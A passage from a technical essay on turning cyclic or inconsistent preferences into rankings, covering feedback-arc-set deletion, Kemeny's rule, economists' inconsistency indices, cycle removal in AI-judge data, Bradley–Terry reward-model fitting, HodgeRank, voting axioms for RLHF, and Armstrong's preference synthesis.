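This is because every complete ranking of n options has the same number of arrows, n(n − 1)/2. Each extra removal therefore requires one extra addition, so minimising total edits also minimises removals.

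A reader of niplav's earlier draft, *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, suggested counting a removal 1.5 times as much as an addition. This wouldn't change which rankings are best, because the numbers of removals and additions rise together. Giving individual comparisons different weights would change the best rankings, as Kemeny's rule shows. Another reader suggested using people's preferences about their own preferences, which could help settle ties.

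Finding even one best ranking is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that stays fast for every set of comparisons as the number of options grows. niplav proves this by showing that a fast method would also solve Slater's original problem, which researchers already knew to be NP-hard. Kemeny's rule is also NP-hard. Small sets are manageable in practice, and in *Close and Sort*, an exact method for Kemeny's rule took 0.44 seconds on 18 options.

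Liu, Chen and Yan also found a special case that can be solved quickly for any number of options. In this case, each option i has two numbers, xᵢ and yᵢ, and the strength of i over j is xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ. If every y is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model, but other values allow cycles. Each option's two numbers define a line segment. Placing the segments end to end in ranked order and adding one more to close the shape makes a polygon, and the ranking that reverses the least strength gives the polygon the largest area. Sorting the segments by angle finds this ranking, which took 52 microseconds for 18 options. Real strengths fit this pattern only approximately. For larger sets that don't fit it, developers use approximate methods, which may delete more comparisons than necessary.

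The number of tied rankings can also be very large. niplav shows that in the worst case, with n options and no comparisons, all n! rankings are equally good, which means 3,628,800 rankings for ten options. Cycles can also produce many ties, even when the person has compared every pair. Suppose 30 options form ten groups of three, with a cycle inside each group and every option in a higher group preferred to every option in a lower one. Each cycle can be broken in three ways, so there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, best rankings.

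niplav calculated the number of best rankings for every possible set of arrows on up to five options, and conjectures that the average grows without limit as options are added. The conjecture is unproved. The average also covers sets with missing comparisons, so even a proof wouldn't show how many ties to expect from people who compare every pair.

All 59,049 rankings put the ten groups in the same order. niplav proves more generally that if a person prefers everything in one group to everything in another, every best ranking places the first group above the second. A cycle among good responses therefore can't push any of them below a response that loses to all of them.

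The rule gives no similar protection to preferences that are consistent within a group. niplav's motivating case is someone with consistent preferences over fruit and over dairy products, but not over food in general. It would be natural to expect at least one of the best rankings to leave the preferences over fruit alone. The following counterexample, with four options, shows that this can fail:

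- The person prefers d to c.
- The person prefers c to both a and b.
- The person prefers both a and b to d.
- The person has not compared a with b.

The two loops, one through a and one through b, both use the arrow from d to c. Reversing that arrow breaks both loops, and no other single reversal does. The best rankings are therefore c, a, b, d and c, b, a, d. Both put c above d, even though the preference for d over c is consistent when those two options are considered alone. niplav extends the construction to consistent groups of any size, so that every best ranking changes at least one preference within the group.

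The four-option example in *Close and Sort* has the same structure, with C over A corresponding to d over c. Reversing a comparison can override the least total preference strength because that comparison conflicts with many others, even if the person feels more strongly about it than about any one of them. Kemeny's rule would keep d over c if it were stronger than the lowest combined strength of two other comparisons whose reversal would break the loops.

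Under any rule, preserving every consistent group in at least one ranking can require a number of rankings that grows exponentially with the number of cycles. In the example with ten stacked cycles, a largest consistent group contains one arrow from each cycle, so there are 3¹⁰ such groups. One ranking can keep at most two of the three arrows in each cycle, so it preserves at most 2¹⁰ of these groups. Preserving all of them therefore takes at least 58 rankings. With n cycles, it takes at least 1.5ⁿ.

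niplav further conjectures that, as the number of options grows, the fewest-reversals rule on average preserves almost none of the largest consistent groups, and that there are almost no cases in which it preserves all of them. Another conjecture is that sets of more than seven options continue to include some for which the rule preserves none. These are also unproved, and the calculations behind them cover all cases with up to five options and only some with six or seven. In the same calculations, HodgeRank, a least-squares method for fitting scores, preserved consistent groups less often on average.

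### How economists measure the loss

When economists delete choices, they usually want to measure how inconsistent a person is, but their measures also imply a ranking. The Houtman–Maks index, from 1985, is based on the largest subset of a person's choices that a transitive preference could explain. The loss is the number of choices left out, so each one counts equally.

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, propose the swaps index, which also accounts for how bad each choice is under the ranking. For every choice, it counts the available options ranked above the one the person picked, then finds the ranking with the smallest total. If the ranking is A, B, C, D and the person picks D when all four are available, the swaps index adds 3, while the Houtman–Maks index discards one choice. If the person picks B instead, the swaps index adds only 1, but the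 Houtman–Maks index still discards one choice.

The two indices agree when every choice is between two options, because at most one option can rank above the chosen one. Suppose the person in the three-option example makes 100 choices for each pair, in the expected proportions. The ranking A, B, C contradicts 87 of the 300 choices: 2 for B over A, 12 for C over B, and 73 for C over A. C, A, B contradicts 117 and B, C, A contradicts 137. Both indices therefore select A, B, C with a loss of 87. Minimizing this loss is Kemeny's rule with numbers of choices in place of log odds.

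*A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* describes another measure, the money pump index of Echenique, Lee and Shum, which adds up the wealth a person could lose through cycles in their purchases. In machine learning, *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) measures a language model's inconsistency by the size of the minimum feedback arc set in its preference graph, and compares this with the size in graphs whose arrows point in random directions. Such a number shows how far preferences are from some transitive ranking, but not whether the person would accept that ranking.

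Apesteguia and Ballester interpret the swaps as a loss of welfare. This interpretation makes sense if the person has a stable transitive preference and sometimes fails to act on it. For many models of such a person, minimising swaps recovers the true preference. But if Baumann is right about Fred, the diner with cyclic lunch preferences, Fred has no underlying ranking to recover. The index would measure his welfare by a ranking he doesn't hold and count one of his considered choices as a mistake.

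### Deleting cycles from AI judges' data

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human annotators to compare responses. These AI judges also produce cycles, and two methods from 2025 remove the cycles by deleting comparisons.

In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) filter the data they use to train a judge. A large model, Qwen2.5-Max, first compares responses from 14 language models in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. If the verdict changes with the order, they record a tie. They then find clusters of responses connected by loops, rank the responses in each cluster by number of wins, and discard any comparison that disagrees with that ranking. This filter removes about 20% of the comparisons.

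This deletes more comparisons than breaking the loops requires. In the three-option example, each option wins once, so the method would discard all three comparisons and the compiled objective would treat the options as tied. That avoids choosing arbitrarily which comparison to reverse, but it loses the information that A beats B far more reliably than C beats A.

The researchers trained one smaller judge on the full data and another on the filtered data. With filtering, non-transitivity, measured as the share of responses in a cyclic cluster, fell from 64.28% to 50.50%, and agreement with human judgments rose from 66.5% to 67.1%.

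The measure of non-transitivity can make a small inconsistency look large. If a judge ranks 14 responses perfectly, except that it prefers the worst to the best, all 14 are on one loop. The measure then gives 100%, although reversing one of the 91 comparisons would remove every cycle. The change in human agreement, 0.6 percentage points, is also small and would be 15 answers in a set of 2,500 comparisons. Without a third judge trained after deleting the same number of comparisons at random, we can't tell how much of the gain came from removing cycles.

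*Taming the Judge* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes a random comparison of this kind. During reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes several responses to a prompt, and an AI judge compares every pair. The paper's method removes a minimum feedback arc set and scores each response by its remaining wins minus losses. Training then rewards the higher-scoring responses.

They tested the alternatives on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts:

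| What happened to the cycles | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Left alone | 51.2 |
| Broken at random | 51.6 |
| Broken by reversing comparisons | 51.0 |
| Broken by removing the fewest comparisons | 52.7 |

Removing the fewest comparisons did better than breaking cycles at random, which suggests that consistency alone doesn't explain the gain. But the differences are small, and each score is the highest from any training step in two runs, so chance is more likely to have affected the results. Another AI model, GPT-4.1, judged the benchmark, so the result is not direct evidence of better agreement with people.

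The method also makes arbitrary choices when a cycle is symmetrical. The judge records only wins, losses and ties, not how strong each preference is. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the raw scores are all zero. Removing C over A gives A a score of 1, B a score of 0 and C a score of −1. Removing A over B instead would put B first and A last. Training would then reward whichever response the program put first, although the judge's verdicts give no reason to prefer it.

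The scores can reverse comparisons that the method keeps, even when no loops remain. Suppose three responses each beat X, X beats Y, and those three tie with Y. There is no loop, so the method deletes nothing. X has one win and three losses, for a score of −2, while Y has one loss, for a score of −1. The compiled objective therefore ranks Y above X, although the judge preferred X. A developer who checks only the deleted comparisons would miss this reversal.

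### Does better agreement show that the cycles were errors?

If deleting comparisons makes a judge agree with people more often, the deleted comparisons were probably less accurate on average than the rest, but most of them may still have been correct. Suppose 67 of 100 comparisons match human judgments, and a filter removes 20, of which 12 match. Of the remaining 80, 55 match, so agreement rises from 67% to about 69% even though the filter removed more correct comparisons than incorrect ones.

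The human data in *ELSPR* can't show whether people's own preferences over the same responses would have formed a cycle, because each question has only two responses and a cycle needs at least three. People also disagree with one another. *ELSPR* cites 65.7% agreement between human annotators, which is close to the agreement it reports between its judges and people.

*Taming the Judge* contains some evidence against treating cycles as a simple sign of poor judgment. Across four ways of prompting the same judge, the more accurate prompts also produced more cycles, with a correlation of 0.98. The most accurate prompt chose the right response 85.7% of the time and produced cycles in 6.7% of cases, compared with 76.8% and 2.3% for the least accurate. Four prompts are too few to establish a general pattern, and ties may explain part of the correlation. Frequent ties lower a judge's accuracy, because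 a tie counts as a wrong answer, but they also leave fewer strict preferences that could form a cycle.

A better test would be to collect human judgments on every pair among three or more responses and check whether people disagree with the deleted comparisons more often than with the kept ones. If the same people also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, removing that cycle from the judge's data makes the judge match their preferences less closely.

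Finding out why the judge's cycles arise would also help. An appendix to *ELSPR* traces some of them to conflicting criteria. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by giving an AI judge a checklist for each of 100 prompts. The judge compared responses in two ways, on the whole checklist at once and on each item separately. Judging the items separately produced fewer cycles but did not eliminate them.

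Cycles that disappear when raters judge each criterion separately probably came from combining criteria, as in Muñoz's example of philosophers who each win on different qualities. Deleting a comparison from such a cycle in effect chooses which criterion to override, and a developer who keeps the separate judgments can at least see which one it was. Cycles that remain within a single criterion look more like inconsistency, though a criterion such as "well written" can still combine several qualities.

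## Fitting a score to cyclic comparisons

Developers of reward models usually skip the deletion step and fit one score per response to all the comparisons at once, so nobody decides which comparison in a cycle to drop. The fitted scores still fail to reproduce at least one comparison in the cycle, and which one depends on how often each pair appears in the data as well as on what people prefer.

### How developers fit a reward model

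Each training record contains a prompt, the response a person preferred and the response they rejected. The reward model is usually a language model with a final layer that outputs a single number, r. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted probability that a person prefers response y to response z is

σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The function σ converts log odds back into a probability. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average of −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). The loss for a comparison is 0.31 if the winner's score is 1 higher than the loser's, and 1.31 if it is 1 lower.

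For one pair alone, the loss is smallest when the score difference equals the log odds of people's choices. In a loop with a nonzero cycle sum, the scores can't match every pair, so a better fit to one comparison means a worse fit to another. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out how training makes this trade. They show that the loss equals a constant plus the average, over the compared pairs, of

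p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

where p is the actual probability of a choice and q is the predicted one. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two agree and grows as they separate. Each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data. If some set of scores matches every probability, these weights don't affect the answer. Otherwise they help determine which comparisons the scores reverse.

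Pukdee and colleagues also identify a kind of dataset that the Bradley–Terry model always fits. A developer builds it by drawing each "preferred" response from a strong language model and, independently, each "rejected" response from a weak one. A response's score is then the log of the ratio of its probability under the strong model to its probability under the weak one, and every cycle sum is zero. A perfect fit to such data is not evidence that people's preferences have no cycles, because no person compared the responses.

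### Splitting the strengths into two parts

HodgeRank, a least-squares method, makes the trade between comparisons easier to see. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, choose the scores that minimise

Σ w × (strength − score difference)²

where the sum runs over the compared pairs and w is a pair's sampling weight. The score differences are the part of the strengths that scores can reproduce. What remains is the cyclic part. Within it, each option's weighted wins and losses cancel out, so it favours no option overall.

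This is an ordinary regression problem. Its computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of options, so it stays practical for large sets, unlike Kemeny's rule.

When people compare every pair equally often, each option's score is the sum of its strengths over the others, divided by the number of options. In the three-option example:

- A scores (4 − 1)/3 = 1
- B scores (2 − 4)/3 = −2/3
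- C scores (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3

| Comparison | Strength | Score difference | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 4 | 5/3 | 7/3 |
| B over C | 2 | −1/3 | 7/3 |
| C over A | 1 | −4/3 | 7/3 |

Least squares gives the order A, C, B, which reverses two of the three comparisons. Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs both gave A, B, C, which reverses only the weakest, C over A. Least squares also reverses B over C because B has one score for all its comparisons, and its heavy loss to A pulls that score below C's.

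Jiang and colleagues use the size of the cyclic part to measure how far to trust the ranking. Here the squared strengths add up to 21. The cyclic part accounts for 16.3 of that, or 78%, and the scores explain the remaining 22%.

Part of a ranking can be reliable even when the comparisons have a large cyclic part. Jiang and colleagues imagine diners whose pooled preferences form one cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles. If nearly everyone prefers the second group to the first, the scores order the groups correctly, even though the order within each group means little. They also warn that the cyclic part isn't necessarily error or noise.

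### How sampling decides which comparison is lost

For a single loop of comparisons, we can work out exactly which ones least squares reverses. We write sᵢ for the strengths, dᵢ for the fitted score differences, wᵢ for the sampling weights and S for the cycle sum. The score differences around a loop add up to zero, so the gaps sᵢ − dᵢ add up to S.

At the best fit, wᵢ(sᵢ − dᵢ) is the same for every comparison. If it were larger for one than for another, shifting a little of the gap from the first to the second would reduce the total squared error. Each gap is therefore proportional to 1/wᵢ:

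sᵢ − dᵢ = S(1/wᵢ) / Σ(1/wⱼ)

With S positive, the fit reverses comparison i when dᵢ is negative, which means

sᵢ < S(1/wᵢ) / Σ(1/wⱼ)

Each comparison absorbs a share of the cycle sum, and the pairs that people compare least often absorb the most. With equal weights, the threshold is the average strength in the loop. In the three-option example that average is 2.33, so the comparisons of strength 2 and 1 both fall below it.

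Xing proves that Bradley–Terry scores approach these least-squares scores as the strengths (log odds) get smaller, with an error that shrinks like the cube of the strengths. If all three strengths in the example are multiplied by 0.1, the person makes the preferred choice about 60%, 55% and 52.5% of the time, and Bradley–Terry gives the same order as least squares in every row of the table below. At the original strengths, it often gives a different order, shown in the last column.

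| How often people compare A–B, B–C and C–A | Least-squares order | Comparisons it reverses | Bradley–Terry order at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | A, C, B | B over C, C over A | A, B, C |
| 1 : 4 : 1 | A, B, C | C over A | B, A, C |
| 1 : 1 : 10 | C, A, B | B over C | C, B, A |
| 0.1 : 1 : 1 | B, C, A | A over B | B, C, A |

The person's preferences are the same in every row. Only the number of times the developer asked about each pair differs, yet each option comes first in at least one row.

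The two methods differ at full strength because Bradley–Terry fitting compares probabilities, which level off near certainty. Strengths of 4 and 1 correspond to probabilities of 98% and 73%, which are 48 and 23 percentage points above an even split. The strongest preference therefore affects the fit only about twice as much as the weakest, although it is four times as strong. With equal sampling, the fitted scores are 0.34 for A, −0.14 for B and −0.20 for C, so the model predicts that the person picks A over B 62% of the time, compared with the true figure of 98%.

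Small changes in how often each pair is compared can reverse the ranking. Under least squares, comparing the pairs in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 gives all three options the same score, so the fit misses each comparison by its full strength. At 1 : 2 : 3 the order is A, B, C, and at 1 : 2 : 5 it is C, B, A. Ratios near 1 : 2 : 4 can produce any of the six possible orders.

Developers often set these weights without meaning to, by drawing both responses in a pair from the same language model. Suppose the model produces A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. The pair A–B then has a weight proportional to ab, and the formula gives A over B a share equal to c, the probability of the response outside the pair. If C makes up more than 4/7 of the model's responses, the fit reverses the person's strongest preference.

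This happens because, under this kind of sampling, a response's score is its average strength against the responses the model produces. If the model mostly produces C, the scores mainly reflect how each response does against C. B beats C and A loses to C, so B scores higher than A, even though the person almost always picks A over B.

### When every majority is right and the ranking is wrong

A fit can reverse a comparison even when the preferences contain no cycle. In Xing's example from the opening section, people choose A over B and A over C with strength 0.1, and B over C with strength 0.5. The true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, so every majority favours the better option. With equal sampling, the fit shifts each comparison by a third of the cycle sum of 0.5, or 0.167. This is more than the 0.1 strength of A over B, so the fit ranks B above A. The scores are about 0.33 for B, 0.27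 for A and 0 for C.

Xing finds the same wrong order when all the strengths are four times larger. The model gives B a high score because B clearly beats C, but the difference between B and C is only easier to notice. Comparing A with B more than twice as often as the other pairs would restore the right order, but a developer would know to do this only if they already knew that order.

Collecting more votes on the same pairs doesn't solve the problem. In Xing's model, the strength of a comparison is

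default + attention × true difference

where the default covers influences such as layout or the order in which responses appear. Xing proves that, without limits on the defaults, any set of true values can reproduce any set of choice probabilities. A weak preference may mean that two responses are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way that few people notice.

Response times may help separate these cases. Xing analysed an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the difference, while the response time carried 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Judging angles is much simpler than judging written answers, so the result shows only that response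 times can carry this kind of information.

### What the cyclic part costs

Xing also calculates how much predictive accuracy a developer loses by using a single score. When strengths are small, the best score's extra loss per comparison is about

⅛ × the weighted average of the squared cyclic part

This is in nats, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. A model that does not reduce to a single score could avoid the loss.

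On real votes from Chatbot Arena, the formula predicts a loss of 0.0038 bits per comparison, and the best Bradley–Terry fit loses 0.0034. This agreement is better than expected, since some strengths in the data are as large as 1.8, well outside the range the proof covers. Part of the loss is sampling noise, and Xing's rough correction for it reduces the loss to 0.0013 bits.

To check that the cyclic part was not all noise, Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the fitted Bradley–Terry model, which has no cyclic part. A cyclic share as large as the 4.2% in the real votes would arise by chance less than 1% of the time (p = 0.008). The result held when Xing changed the minimum number of votes per pair from 100 to 50 (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008). It weakened when Xing included ties (p = 0.06) and disappeared when Xing also included pairs with few votes. The evidence for a real cyclic part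 is therefore moderate and depends partly on how one treats the 31% of votes that were ties.

A loss as small as the Arena figure of 0.0034 bits doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. In Xing's three-option example, the formula gives a loss of about 0.005 bits per comparison, but the fit ranks the second-best option first. Making all the strengths in that example ten times smaller would cut the loss a hundredfold and leave the ranking just as wrong. To find out which preferences are lost in a reward model, developers have to compare its ranking with the original choices pair by pair.

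### What richer features change

A reward model turns each response into a list of numbers, called its features, and computes a score from those numbers. Two responses with the same features therefore get the same score.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that a reward model's extra loss splits into two parts. The first comes from features that fail to distinguish responses people judge differently, and the second from preferences that no single score could fit, even with the distinctions the features do make. Richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second, because they expose cycles that coarser features hide. The same split applies to direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

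Their example is a pooled cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two thirds of the time. A, B and C have the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A model given only the first number can't distinguish A from C. Since A beats B two thirds of the time and C beats B one third of the time, the two results average to an even split and the cycle disappears. A model given both numbers can distinguish all three options, so the full cycle remains.

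In this example, the best scores tie all three responses in both cases, so the total loss is the same, at 0.08 bits per comparison. Richer features only move that loss from one part to the other.

Dong and colleagues also tested the split on synthetic data and on human judgments of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. As they added features, the first part of the loss fell and the second rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. They take this as a sign that richer features can make a reward model worse.

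If richer features keep every distinction the coarser ones made, a developer can still build any score that was possible before, so the lowest achievable total loss can't rise. A higher total with more features probably comes from how the researchers fitted the scores, not from the cycles themselves. Coarse features don't recover any comparison lost in a cycle, and they make the loss harder to notice because the data look consistent when described with those features.

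### Fitting as a voting rule

When people compare every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by Borda count, the average probability that people prefer an option to each of the others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this in *Distributional Preference Learning*, assuming unlimited data and a reward model that can give any response any score.

In the three-option example, the person picks A over another option 63% of the time on average, B 45% and C 43%. This explains why Bradley–Terry ranks the options A, B, C, whereas least squares ranked them A, C, B. HodgeRank with equal weights also ranks options by an average, but it averages log odds instead of probabilities.

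Under Borda count, the order of two options depends on which others are in the data. Suppose the developer adds an option D, which C beats 90% of the time and which A and B each beat 60% of the time. C's average rises to 58% and B's only to 50%, so C moves above B even though the person's choices between B and C haven't changed.

Siththaranjan and colleagues focus mainly on "hidden context", which is anything that affects people's choices but that the reward model can't see, such as who is answering. In their example, a college admissions chatbot learns from mostly well-off users who prefer not to read about grants for low-income students, so it learns to leave the grants out. This helps most users slightly but badly harms those who need the money. Borda count measures how often people prefer something, but not how much it matters to them. The researchers also point out that annotators can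 sometimes get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences.

### Can a better loss or better data respect majorities?

Voting theorists have proposed conditions that a fair ranking should meet, and researchers have asked when reward models meet them. Pairwise majority consistency requires the scores to reproduce the majority preferences whenever those preferences form a ranking. Condorcet consistency requires any option that beats every other by majority to come first. The model in Xing's example violates both conditions, since it puts B first even though A wins both of its majority comparisons.

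Xiao, Shi and colleagues prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) that reward models satisfy both conditions when exactly one person labels each pair. They argue that this is common practice because labels are expensive. With one label per pair, every observed probability is 0 or 1, so an option's Borda count depends only on how many comparisons it wins. If the labels form a ranking, the top option wins all its comparisons, the next wins all but one, and so on, so the scores follow the same order.

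The guarantee applies to the recorded labels, which may differ from what people usually prefer. If the person in the three-option example answers each question only once, chance determines whether the developer sees a cycle. About 63% of the time the answers form the cycle, so each option wins once and all three scores tie. About 23% of the time the person happens to pick A over C, which gives the order A, B, C. The remaining cases mostly give other orders.

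For data with several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues propose a modified loss. The developer replaces the labels on each pair with one label for the majority's choice, then fits the scores as usual. The model then ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. This ranking satisfies both conditions if the data cover every pair.

In the three-option example, however, each option has one majority win, so the modified loss always ties all three and loses every comparison, as the filter in *ELSPR* would. Condorcet consistency doesn't help, because no option beats both of the others. Liu, Long and colleagues' results suggest that this is common when there are many responses.

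Reward models with limited features can fail an even weaker condition, Pareto optimality, by scoring one response above another even though every voter prefers the second. Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved this in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) for models whose score is a weighted sum of a response's features.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, asked whether more flexible models or better data would prevent this. Their voters can be principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, each of which ranks responses consistently. More flexible models don't prevent the failure. Three voters are enough to produce it with polynomial scores of any fixed degree, and with small neural networks of any fixed width above one if their parameters are bounded.

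The reason is similar to that for the effect of sampling weights. When voters disagree, large score differences in either direction are penalized because they contradict some of the votes, so the model can't fit every comparison well. Comparisons that appear often, or that are between responses with very different features, influence the result most. The model can fit a rarer comparison poorly even if everyone agrees on it.

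Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a weighted-sum model respects every unanimous preference if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and the two responses in each comparison are always the same distance apart. If the distances vary, covering all directions evenly is not enough. Developers could approximate these conditions by rescaling and reweighting their data.

The fitted scores can still contradict majority preferences under these ideal conditions. The conference abstract of *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* said that uniform data recover the guarantees in general, but the November 2026 revision limits this to unanimous preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that a model should always follow the majority. If 51% of votes favour one principle and 49% another, majority consistency requires the scores to follow the first completely, even though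 a compromise might be better.

None of these conditions settles a true cycle. Pairwise majority consistency applies only when the majority preferences form a ranking, so in a three-way cycle any order satisfies it. Pareto optimality doesn't help either if each voter is consistent, because no comparison in a three-way majority cycle can then be unanimous. If everyone preferred A to B, the majority who preferred B to C would also prefer A to C, but the cycle requires a majority for C over A. For one person with cyclic preferences, Pareto optimality is impossible to satisfy, as Xiao and colleagues note. That person is unanimous about all three comparisons, so the scores would have to respect every one of them, which no scores can do.

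## Building a utility function from one person's conflicting preferences

A method that only deletes comparisons, or fits scores to them, can't account for which preferences a person would most want to keep. In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a research agenda that tries to use this information. He describes how an AI could collect one person's partial and conflicting preferences, including their preferences about their own preferences, and combine them into a single utility function. Doing this by an explicit procedure is called preference synthesis.

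In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong divides the work into finding the preferences in people's mental models and then combining those preferences. He considers the first part more important, though people argue more about the second. In his research agenda, he gave the approach at least a 10% chance of leading to safe AI and a 95% chance of producing some ideas that would help other methods.

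### Collecting the preferences

Armstrong starts from partial preferences, which are judgments within a person's own mental model that compare two situations differing in only one respect. Examples include wishing to be rich rather than poor and not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of muggers. He looks at mental models because behaviour alone can't reveal what someone wants. A person who keeps eating bacon while hoping to lose weight may value the bacon more than losing weight, or may lack willpower. Armstrong accepts that counting these judgments as the person's preferences is the designer's decision.

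Nobody has formed a preference about every situation, so the AI has to ask questions or predict the answers. But questions can create preferences, especially in a long conversation. Armstrong therefore relies on "one-step hypotheticals", short questions that take people only a little way from their normal experience. This allows asking someone to imagine being in space with their family, but not telling them a long story that might sway the answer.

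Each partial preference has a weight that measures its intensity. Armstrong lowers the weight of preferences about extreme situations, such as a world where plants are conscious, even if the person feels certain about those preferences. The AI then groups similar preferences and extends each group to cover all situations. For example, a fear of being mugged might become a general aversion to violence and theft.

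The calculations below treat the strengths 4, 2 and 1 in the three-option example as weights, although the log odds used as strengths so far don't measure how intense a preference is.

### Why Armstrong wants a utility function

Armstrong agrees that human preferences are nothing like a utility function. He wants to build one mainly for stability. He told the Future of Life Institute that people without a utility function lose value needlessly, and that they will come under pressure to adopt one as they gain more control over their own minds. He would rather begin with a good utility function than let people's preferences drift into a bad one. Utility functions are also easier to transfer between agents or situations.

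The stability argument has the same weakness as the money pump argument, since people can stop trading. The drift Armstrong expects is a prediction about people and doesn't follow from the cycle alone.

Armstrong doesn't expect the result to be neat. He warns that seeking an elegant utility function could be dangerous "if genuine human preferences get sacrificed for elegance". In an earlier version of the proposal, *Resolving human values completely and adequately*, he complains that complete theories such as hedonic utilitarianism ignore large parts of what people value, while careful work on trolley problems covers only a tiny part. He prefers a rough method that includes everything. He similarly distrusts idealized reflection because a person who is indifferent to everything is already perfectly consistent.

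### The energy formula

Armstrong first scored outcomes by adding half of each comparison's weight to the preferred outcome and subtracting half from the other. *Toy model piece 5: combining partial preferences* explains why he gave this up. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C, A to C, B to D and B to E, each with weight 1. A has two wins and scores 1. B has three wins and one loss, and also scores 1. They tie even though the person prefers A to B, and adding a preference for B over another outcome, F, would put B ahead. *Taming the Judge* scores responses by wins minus losses, which has the same fault.

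Addition also counts some information twice. The preferences for A over B and B over C already put A above C by 1. Adding the preference for A over C doubles the gap to 2.

Armstrong's replacement chooses the utilities that minimise a quantity he calls energy. When each preference compares two outcomes, it is

energy = Σ w × (w − utility gap)²

Inside the brackets, the weight w sets the target gap, so a preference of weight 4 means the preferred outcome should score 4 higher. Outside the brackets, w sets how much missing that target matters. Armstrong notes that these could be separate numbers for some agents, but he thinks they usually go together in humans. People who only slightly prefer one outcome generally don't mind much if the order comes out wrong. If a partial preference compares more than two outcomes, the formula averages over its pairs.

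In his own example, a person prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each with weight 1. The first two preferences alone would put A above C by 2, and the third alone would put it above by 1. By symmetry, the gaps from A to B and from B to C are equal. If each is x, the energy is

2(1 − x)² + (1 − 2x)²

This is smallest when x = 2/3, so A ends up above C by 4/3.

For the three-option cycle, the formula is least squares weighted by the strengths instead of the sampling weights. Each comparison therefore misses its target by an amount proportional to 1/w, and the misses add up to the cycle sum of 7.

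| Comparison | Weight and target gap | Miss | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| B over C | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C over A | 1 | 4 | −3 |

The formula places A 3 above both B and C, which tie. It loses two comparisons, because it reverses the preference for C over A and turns the preference for B over C into a tie. Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs lose only the preference for C over A.

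In any loop of three, the formula keeps a comparison exactly when the square of its weight is greater than the product of the other two weights. For B over C, 2² equals 4 × 1, so B and C tie, but a small change in weight would break the tie. If the weight of C over A were 1.1, the formula would put C above B, and at 0.9 it would put B above C. The order of B and C therefore depends on how strongly the person prefers C to A.

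On the other hand, the formula avoids one problem with reward models, which is that asking about a pair more often gives that comparison more influence. With the formula, asking more often only makes the estimate of the pair's weight more accurate.

If all the weights in a cycle are equal, all the options tie and every comparison misses its target by its full weight. This holds for cycles of any length and weights of any size. A person could feel very strongly about all three comparisons between A, B and C and still end up with a utility function that gives them the same value, which is the kind of flat preference Armstrong wanted to avoid.

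Jan Kirchner saw a similar effect when training a neural network on pairwise choices between items in a list. The network learned a utility for each item and recovered the right order even when 10% of the choices were random. When Kirchner made some of the preferences form a loop, the network still produced a reasonable overall ranking, but it gave the items near the loop similar utilities. Kirchner suggested that items people can't reliably tell apart may in fact have similar utilities.

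A near-tie makes sense if the loop comes from hesitation or noise. It makes much less sense if the person is sure of every comparison, because it then represents an indifference they don't feel. One commenter on the experiment imagined someone who prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate, chocolate to mint, and mint to vanilla. A coach using least squares would advise them to like all three equally, while a coach trying to keep as many comparisons as possible would tell them to reverse one. The commenter thought the choice depends on whether you mind arbitrary decisions more than losing preferences.

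### Preferences about preferences

A meta-preference is a preference about what to prefer, such as wanting to be more generous. In Armstrong's agenda, meta-preferences raise or lower the weights of other preferences but don't automatically override them. For example, a vague wish to live by some formal standard need not outweigh a strong love for a particular person.

This could help with a cycle. Suppose the person in the three-option example, on reflection, endorses C over A firmly enough to add 2 to its weight. The weights are now 4, 2 and 3. Since 3² is greater than 4 × 2, the formula keeps C over A and gives the order C, A, B. It now drops B over C, even though the person said nothing against that comparison.

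A weaker endorsement makes the result worse. Adding only 1 makes the weights 4, 2 and 2, which gives the order A, C, B. This order still contradicts the preference for C over A, and it now also reverses the preference for B over C, where there was previously a tie.

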